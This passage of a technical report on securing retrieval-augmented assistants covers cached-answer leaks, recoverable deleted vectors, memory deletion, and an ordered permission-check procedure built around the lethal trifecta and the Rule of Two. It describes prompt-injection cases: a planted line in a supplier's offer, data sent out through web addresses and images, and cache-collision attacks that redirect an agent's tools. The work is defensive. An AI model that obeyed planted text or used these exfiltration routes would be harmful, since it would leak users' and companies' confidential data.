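A semantic cache stores questions with their answers. If a new question is similar enough to a stored one, it returns the old answer without searching or calling the model. Suppose the head of personnel asks about the former buyer's severance terms, and Ana asks nearly the same thing an hour later. A shared cache could give her the first answer, and no document filter would run because no search took place. The cache has to store the permissions of every document used to produce an answer and check each new requester against them.

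A stored answer can also become wrong when its source documents change. *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shah, 2026) presents a method that reuses an answer only if the questions are similar, a new search finds much of the same evidence, the source versions are still valid, and the new evidence supports the answer. In a test where documents had changed, ordinary caching returned wrong answers for 51.5% of queries, compared with 1.5% for Shah's method. None of the four conditions directly checks the requester's permissions. But if the new search applies Ana's permissions, it won't find the severance letter, so the method should reject the old answer for lack of evidence.

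*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) explains that a cache is useful only if it treats similar questions as the same, and that this lets an attacker write a question that matches another user's. The attacks in its tests replaced other users' answers and changed which tools an agent called.

### Deleted entries that remain on disk

Deleting a document from a vector database often only hides it from searches. Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, stored 5,000 records in each of three systems and tried to delete 500. In ChromaDB, searches no longer returned the deleted records, but the researchers recovered all 500 vectors by reading the index file directly. The FAISS index they tested has no delete function. They couldn't read Weaviate's files this way, but its storage grew after the deletion, which suggests the vectors were still there.

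A model trained to do so can partly turn a vector back into text. One such model recovered 25.5% of people's names and 46.4% of locations from 98 deleted Wikipedia biographies. It recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes until the researchers trained it further on medical text. Liu and colleagues warn that a low recovery rate, like the first result on the clinical notes, is due to a weak attacker rather than a strong defence.

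The attacker needs access to the raw files, so Ana couldn't do this through her assistant. A dishonest administrator or someone who obtains a backup could. Liu and colleagues describe the vectors as recoverable until somebody rebuilds the index, but Chakraborttii and colleagues point out that rebuilding doesn't affect copies made earlier.

One paper proposes encrypting the deleted vectors and destroying the key. In its test, this took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors and left nothing recoverable. It also reduced search recall from 100% to 90.4%, because the encrypted vectors stayed in the index. The key must be unrecoverable, and an ordinary database deletion can leave it on disk, just as it can leave vectors. Because the method, as described, encrypts vectors only when someone asks for deletion, earlier backups would still contain readable copies. A company also needs a deadline for destroying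 old backups.

### What a withdrawal has to reach

To withdraw one user's access to a document, the software only has to withhold every copy from that user, since colleagues can keep using it. Deleting the document means removing the copies for everyone. *Always-On Agents* (2026) lists where copies may be: raw logs, summaries, embeddings, cached prompts, earlier search results, shared memories and skills the agent has learned.

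*AfterDeleteBench* (2026) shows that deleting the original record doesn't remove a summary made from it. Finding and deleting related entries helps, but it misses facts that someone can work out by combining several entries. *MemCut* (2026) found that facts spread over a chain of relationships were the most recoverable after cleanup in 12 of 16 configurations. The entries in such a chain name the relevant people and companies but don't share the wording of the deletion request, which may be why a similarity search misses them.

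It is more reliable to record each entry's sources when the software creates the entry. Current formats for exchanging agents' memories only partly support this. *MemShift* (2026) compares three of them, and only one can record the version of a source document. That format makes the field optional and has no rule for what to do when the source changes.

An agent's notes about its own permissions should also record the grants behind them. In an example from *ResidualAuth* (2026), two earlier grants together allow an agent to edit a document. If the agent's memory keeps both grants, the software can tell that revoking the first ends the agent's right to edit. If the memory keeps only the conclusion "may edit", the software can't connect the later revocation to that permission.

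### Re-checking stored text or discarding it

A company can enforce a withdrawal of access by checking every stored item each time before it enters the context. With 90 items in a conversation and 20 more turns, that is 1,800 checks, which the software can send in batches. The method takes effect on the next turn, applies to Ana without affecting her colleagues, and restores her access automatically if the company reverses a mistaken withdrawal. However, a summary of 12 documents needs 12 checks, and the software must withhold the whole summary if Ana has lost access to any of them.

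The check also depends on an accurate record of what is still valid. When Shen and colleagues gave the memory systems ordinary text announcing a new rule, three of the five didn't mark the old rule as revoked in any of the nine scenarios. Zep marked it in six but didn't pass that mark to the application. The researchers built a guard that also compares records and withholds the older of two that conflict. With mem0 it eliminated the remaining unsafe actions, but with Zep it reduced them only from 364 to 315 in 810 trials. With cognee, unsafe actions rose from 44 to 53 because the guard also matched pairs of conflicting records that weren't an old rule and its replacement.

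The alternative is to discard everything derived from a source when its permissions change. This requires no work on turns when nothing has changed, and it removes text from places a check might miss. But it relies on the source system reporting the change promptly, which connectors often fail to do. It also works poorly when only one person loses access. If Ana lost access to one document, deleting a shared summary that drew on it would take the summary away from the whole department.

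Re-checking therefore suits changes to a document's read permissions, and discarding suits deletions and corrections. After a correction, the software should withdraw the derived text, rebuild it, and check the new version before releasing it. *Always-On Agents* describes a design of this kind that brought the use of invalid memories close to zero.

Neither method works for a summary without recorded sources, and *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as an open question how reliably current memory systems can trace such dependencies. If the software still has the original conversation, it can treat the summary as derived from everything in that conversation. Otherwise, the cautious choice is to delete the summary and have the agent write a new one from documents that the requester is still allowed to read.

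## What to verify before the model is called

The search has returned six items for Ana, and the control layer has to decide how to handle each one before it calls the model. The checks from the earlier sections can run as one procedure. Their order matters because some checks need the results of others, and because the software shouldn't fetch a document until it has confirmed that the requester is allowed to have it.

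### The checks in order

The procedure takes the request, the limits of the current task, everything already in the conversation, and the tools the assistant could use next. It returns a context and a list of tools, which may be shorter than the list it received.

```
prepare_call(request, task, history, tools):

  1. user, agent = verify(request.tokens)
       on failure: stop the run

  2. scope = what the token allows AND what the task needs
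       on failure: stop the run

  3. if the task doesn't permit this retrieval:
       skip it and ask the user

  4. ids = search(request.query, scope) + ids of items in history
     drop every id that the policy doesn't permit for this user

  5. drop every id whose permission is no longer current

  6. for each remaining id:
       item = fetch(id)
       check its signature, author and version
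         altered: drop the item
         unknown: keep it, but as untrusted

  7.   attach labels: permitted readers, integrity, sources

  8. while the items and tools together break a rule:
       restrict a tool or remove an item

  9. context = instructions + user's request + labelled items

 10. write the record
       on failure: don't call the model

  return context, tools
```

OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes one way to carry out steps 1 and 2. When a user starts a task, the company issues a token tied to that user and to the running agent. The agent's software then exchanges the token for a short-lived credential that covers one resource and one action.

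Step 3 is necessary because a valid credential doesn't show that an action belongs to the task. In the guide's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing the subscription means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that job. The same applies to reading data. Ana may open her own payslip, but her assistant has no reason to fetch it when comparing two suppliers.

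Steps 4 and 5 work on identifiers, so the software can reject a document without loading its text. *Privacy Conductor* specifies the same order of search, decision and fetch. The software also applies the scope to the search, so forbidden documents can't affect the ranking.

A document can still change between the decision and the fetch. If the store returns a newer version than the one the decision covered, the software should send that item back to step 4.

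The software writes the record before the call, so that the company still has a record of what the model received if the system crashes. After the call, it adds any tool the agent used, the destination and the result. Identifiers, versions, labels and decisions are usually enough. Logging the full text would create another copy of the personnel files to protect, and OpenAI also advises keeping sensitive content in logs to a minimum.

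### Evidence, failures and timeouts

| Check | Evidence | Type of answer | If it fails or times out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Requester and agent | Signed tokens, the login service's public key | Deterministic | Stop the run |
| 2. Scope | Permissions, intended service and expiry time in the token | Deterministic | Stop the run |
| 3. Task | Limits set when the user started the task | Deterministic, but turning an ordinary request into limits is a judgement | Skip the retrieval and ask the user |
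| 4. Permission | Each candidate's label, the user's groups | Deterministic | Drop the item |
| 5. Current permission | The source system's present record | Deterministic | Drop the item |
| 6. Origin and integrity | Signature, sender, edit history, recorded sources | Deterministic for a signature, a judgement if software has to guess the author | Drop an altered item; after a timeout, label the item untrusted |
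| 7. Labels | Results of the earlier checks | Deterministic | Use the strictest label |
| 8. Combination | All labels in the context, the list of tools | Deterministic | Restrict a tool, remove an item or ask for approval; after a timeout, remove every tool that can send or change anything |
| 9. Assembly | The labelled items, the model's input limit | Deterministic | Don't call the model |
| 10. Record | The decisions so far | Deterministic | Don't call the model |

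A deterministic check always gives the same result for the same evidence, whatever the retrieved text contains. The result can still be wrong if somebody set the label or the permission incorrectly.

A company can add a scan for planted instructions at step 6, but only to remove an item or restrict a tool, because the scan's result is a judgement. OpenAI makes the same distinction between enforced controls and advisory checks, and warns against relying on advisory checks alone to prevent anything that must not happen automatically.

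Failing closed on one item disrupts far less work than stopping the whole run. Suppose each step of the loop makes five calls to outside services, and each service answers 99.9% of calls in time. A ten-step run makes 50 calls, so if any late answer stopped the run, $1-0.999^{50}$, or about 5%, of runs would fail. Dropping only the affected item lets the run continue. A single retry would recover most of these cases, though it wouldn't help during an outage.

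The assistant should tell Ana when a source didn't respond, because otherwise she might mistake an incomplete comparison for a complete one. The message should name the system, not the document ("the contract archive isn't available"), and the software should show it whether or not the search had found anything there.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Unlike the other checks, the combination check can fail even when every item and every tool is acceptable on its own. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the best-known version, with three conditions that EchoLeak met: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.

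Each of the three is broader than it may seem. An inbox is both private data and untrusted content, since anyone can send an email to it. A tool that loads an image or opens a web address can communicate externally, because the address can contain stolen text. A link can send out text in the same way if the user clicks it. Willison's example of one set of tools that combined all three is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issue reports that an attacker may have written, open private code repositories, and publish proposed changes.

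Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it can process untrustworthy input;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent needs human supervision or another reliable check. Willison's list concerns data theft, but Meta's last property is wider than his and also covers actions such as deleting a folder or making a payment.

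For step 8, the rule becomes a sum. Let $u$ be 1 if anything in the context is untrusted, $p$ be 1 if the agent has access to private data or sensitive systems, and $e$ be 1 if any tool can send or change something without approval. Otherwise each is 0. The model call may go ahead if

$$u+p+e\le 2$$

The value of $p$ has to depend on the tools as well as the text. If the assistant can search the company's index at the next step, whoever wrote a hostile web page can try to make it do so, even when the context contains nothing but that page.

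When the sum is 3, the software has to remove one property. Meta describes three options for an email assistant. It could process mail only from trusted senders, which keeps out most planted text. It could run in a test environment with no private data. Or it could send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

An agent can also change which properties it has during a session, if the change goes in one direction. It might browse the web with no access to internal systems, then turn off outside communication before opening internal documents. It can't safely turn communication back on afterwards, because the web text is still in the context.

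### Criticisms of both rules

Willison's list leaves out harm that requires neither private data nor a way to send anything out, such as a planted instruction to cancel an order. Meta's rule covers this case if the company applying it classifies the order system as sensitive, but people may disagree about which systems qualify.

The diagram published with Meta's rule overstates how much protection the rule gives. According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the diagram labels any combination of two properties "Safe". But an agent with no private data that reads hostile pages and can post messages could still send abuse or spam to thousands of people. Meta is more careful in its own text, where it says the rule doesn't prevent spam, excessive privileges or misleading answers and warns that designs that satisfy the rule can still fail.

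Human approval is another weak point. Evoke Security (2025) objects that it shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails", and calls the rule a good starting point but not enough. Meta concedes that a user may blindly confirm a warning. Approval works better when requests are rare and specific. Ana has almost nothing to check in a request to approve "use email" unless it also shows the recipient, the whole message and the documents the message draws on.

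The sum is also crude because it counts properties without tracking which data goes to whom. Suppose the assistant may write only to trusted recipients, and both of Ana's suppliers are on the approved list. An email that gives one supplier the other's prices would satisfy this version of the rule. Checking the labels for permitted readers would block it, so step 8 needs both tests.

Sessions are less separate than Meta's rule assumes. If a stored note or a message from another agent has lost its "untrusted" label, the software will set $u$ to 0 when it should be 1.

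Willison advises users who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta entirely. This is safe, but an assistant that can't combine email, files and the web is much less useful. He is also sceptical of products that promise to detect attacks, and notes that catching 95% of them is a failing grade in web security. He says vendors fixed almost all of the reported attacks promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data was sent out. For most companies, restricting outbound data is also the least disruptive choice, because the agent can still read.

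### Ana's six items

Ana's tokens are valid, her task is to compare two suppliers and draft a reply to the one that sent the offer, and searching the index and the web belongs to that task. Steps 1 to 3 therefore pass. The remaining steps give these results:

| Item | Deciding check | Outcome | What the assistant may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Buying policy | Origin: the purchasing manager approved this version | Admitted as trusted | Let the policy determine how it compares the offers |
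| (B) Supplier's offer | Combination: an outsider's text, together with private data and an email tool | Admitted as untrusted evidence | Use the price and delivery terms, but not send email |
| (C) Severance letter | Permission: only the personnel department may read it | Dropped before the fetch | Continue without mentioning the letter |
| (D) Old contract | Current permission: an administrator withdrew Ana's access yesterday | Dropped before the fetch | Look for the other supplier's terms elsewhere |
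| (E) Web page on prices | Combination: an unknown author's text, together with private data and an email tool | Admitted as untrusted evidence | Compare its prices with other sites, but not send email |
| (F) Stored note | Origin: its record lists the offer as its source | Admitted with the offer's labels | Use it as a reminder, but not as a second source |

The index still lists Ana as a reader of the contract, so only the live check at step 5 detects that she no longer has access. The software would also drop the contract if the contract archive didn't respond.

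The note passes only because the assistant recorded its source. Without that record, the control layer should leave the note out. Ana would lose nothing here, since the offer itself is available.

The planted line is part of the offer, so it enters the context unless a scan finds it. The combination check limits what the line can do. The table below shows the sum for different contexts while the assistant still has an unrestricted email tool:

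| Items in the context | Untrusted text ($u$) | Private access ($p$) | Outside effects ($e$) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Policy and offer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Policy and web page | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Policy, offer, web page and note | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

With only the policy in the context, the assistant could keep the email tool, but the reader labels would limit its emails to purchasing staff. Adding either the offer or the web page raises the sum to 3. The offer would raise it to 3 even without the policy, because the supplier's prices are also confidential. The web page is public, but its author could try to get the assistant to send out whatever else it can read.

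David C passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that leads to the same result. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A web page's author is not allowed to send email in Ana's name, so an assistant that has just read the page should not be either. Taken literally, the rule would also stop the comparison, because an outsider is not allowed to search the company's index. Applying the rule only to tools that send or change things is more practical, and lets the assistant keep reading under Ana's permissions.

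The software restricts the email tool, because removing the offer and the web page would leave nothing to compare. Ana asked for a draft, which the assistant can write without sending anything. The software therefore replaces "send email" with "save draft", takes the recipient from Ana's own selection and allows no attachments. The planted line may still affect the draft's wording, but no email goes out until Ana sends it.

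Ana's approval also settles a conflict between the labels. A draft based on everything in the context might reveal the buying policy, so it can be sent only to purchasing staff, but Ana wants to send it to a supplier. She can read the draft and approve it if she decides it reveals nothing confidential, or the software can have a separate model call write the reply from only the offer and the web page.

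Data can also leak through web addresses. If the assistant can open any address, the planted line could make it visit one that contains the other supplier's prices. Meta's travel assistant example suggests letting the assistant open only addresses that a trusted source returned, never one it built itself. The display also has to remove links and images that could carry data, as EchoLeak showed.

### Running the procedure again at every step

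The assistant now has one supplier's offer but not the other's terms, because it can't access the old contract. It proposes searching Ana's mailbox. Because this is a new retrieval, the procedure starts again from step 1.

Several check results may have changed since the first run. Ana's token may have expired, or someone may have withdrawn another permission. The context now includes untrusted text that may have influenced the new search, so step 3 has to compare the search with the limits set in Ana's request, not with the model's latest account of its task. If the mailbox search finds the second supplier's offer, the labels also become stricter, because only purchasing staff may read text that draws on both offers. A draft that could have gone to the first supplier before the search may now contain a competitor's prices.

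The context can change between model calls, so the software has to repeat the checks before each call. It doesn't have to verify the signature on an unchanged item again, and it can send the permission checks for all the items in one batch. But it has to combine all the labels again each time, and it has to keep a restriction on a tool in place as long as the text that caused it could still have an influence.

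The published measurements suggest that most of the checks are fast:

| Check | Measured time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Login service, finding the store, access policy | about 19 ms per search | Arceo and Narsing |
| Signatures and log entries for eight stored notes | 0.72 ms | Ouyang and Hou |
| Signing and checking a label on a tool result | about 0.017 ms | Yocam and colleagues |
| User's earlier messages after a summary | at most 0.4 ms | Fei and colleagues |

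Together these add about 20 milliseconds per step, or a fifth of a second over ten steps, which would be hard to notice beside the model calls. This is only a rough estimate, because the figures come from different systems and machines. It also leaves out the slowest parts. A live permission check may wait on a remote file system or a slow database query. A scan by another model can take seconds, and a person's approval can take much longer.

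### Official guidance

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends prioritizing deterministic safeguards on what a system can do over attempts to keep hostile text out. Developers should assume that an attacker who can reach the model can use its tools, and ask what the worst result would be. If the company can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early attempts may show up as failures. The denials recorded at step 10 serve the same purpose.

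The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, published the third edition of its Top 10 for LLM applications in early August 2026. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a security company, reports that the list draws on 7,714 incidents from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Incident data account for 25% of the ranking, and a vote among practitioners counts for more.

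OWASP again ranks prompt injection first among LLM risks, although it wouldn't make the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, says teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may be true, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried or victims seldom noticed, and the incident data don't show which explanation is right.

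Like David C, OWASP mainly advises developers to expect hostile text to get past the model eventually, and to limit what the model may do and where its output can go. Citadelo lists more specific measures, such as running tools with the user's permissions, having a person approve high-impact actions, and avoiding tools that can fetch any address or run any command. Excessive agency, which means giving an agent more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires, has risen from sixth place to third.

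The other list covers agents, and two of its entries closely match Ana's case. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes "agent goal hijack" as manipulating an agent's input to change its goals, which the planted line attempts to do. "Memory and context poisoning" covers false or hostile material in document stores and in an agent's memory, so it applies to both the offer and a careless note about it. According to Aikido, OWASP also uses this list to introduce "least agency", the principle that an agent should have only the independence it needs for safe, limited tasks.

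A third entry, "human-agent trust exploitation," bears on approvals. Auth0 summarizes it as using an agent's persuasive, humanlike manner to lead people into unsafe actions. If the offer has misled Ana's assistant, the assistant shouldn't write the message that asks for her approval. Ordinary software should show her the actual recipient and the exact text to be sent.

NIST's contribution is mostly about identity. Under its principles, an agent should have its own identity, minimal and temporary access, and a record it can't alter. These correspond to steps 1, 2 and 10. The principles don't cover how far a supplier's offer may influence a comparison.

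These bodies agree that limits have to hold when the model is wrong, that an agent should have little access, and that someone should be able to reconstruct what it did. They say less about how to combine the checks. David C's post is about influence, and doesn't cover whether the user may read a document or whether an old permission is still valid. OWASP organizes its lists by risk, so a developer still has to decide which check comes first and what happens when one times out. OpenAI's guide comes closer to a sequence, with checks at the start of a task, during it and at its end. It also recommends testing combinations of tools, such as access to sensitive data with a tool that can send it outside. But OpenAI sells agents, and its guide isn't an official standard.

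### What the checks can't establish

The procedure cannot establish whether a statement is true, because step 6 can confirm only who made it and whether anyone has changed it since. OWASP recommends verifying claims before an agent acts on them. This has to happen after the model answers, against a source that can confirm or refute the claims.

Documents that are harmless separately can also reveal a secret together. Suppose Ana may read the meeting-room calendar, the visitor list and the travel bookings. Each item passes its own permission check, but a week of meetings with a competitor's lawyers, followed by two directors' flights to the competitor's head office, suggests a takeover. A company can write rules for combinations it already knows to be sensitive, such as calendars with legal records, but nobody can label every combination in advance, because a context with 90 items contains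 4,005 pairs and many more larger groups. OWASP now judges the severity of a disclosure by what the recipient can learn from it. That is the right standard, but labels on individual documents don't measure what someone can learn by combining them.

If the terms of the severance letter were in the training data, the model could also state them even though the software dropped the letter at step 4. To prevent this, the company has to control what goes into training and check the output. The gate in *Privacy Conductor* controls only what the model receives, so invented answers and text repeated from earlier in a conversation are outside the paper's scope. Step 4 does cover repeated text if the software also checks the conversation history.

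Checks made before the model is called can't predict what it will do with an approved context. The control layer can shorten the list of tools beforehand, but it has to check the tool, arguments and recipient again once the model proposes a call, which may be one nobody expected. As OpenAI points out, blocking a message doesn't undo the model's reading of sensitive data, which may still leak by another permitted route.
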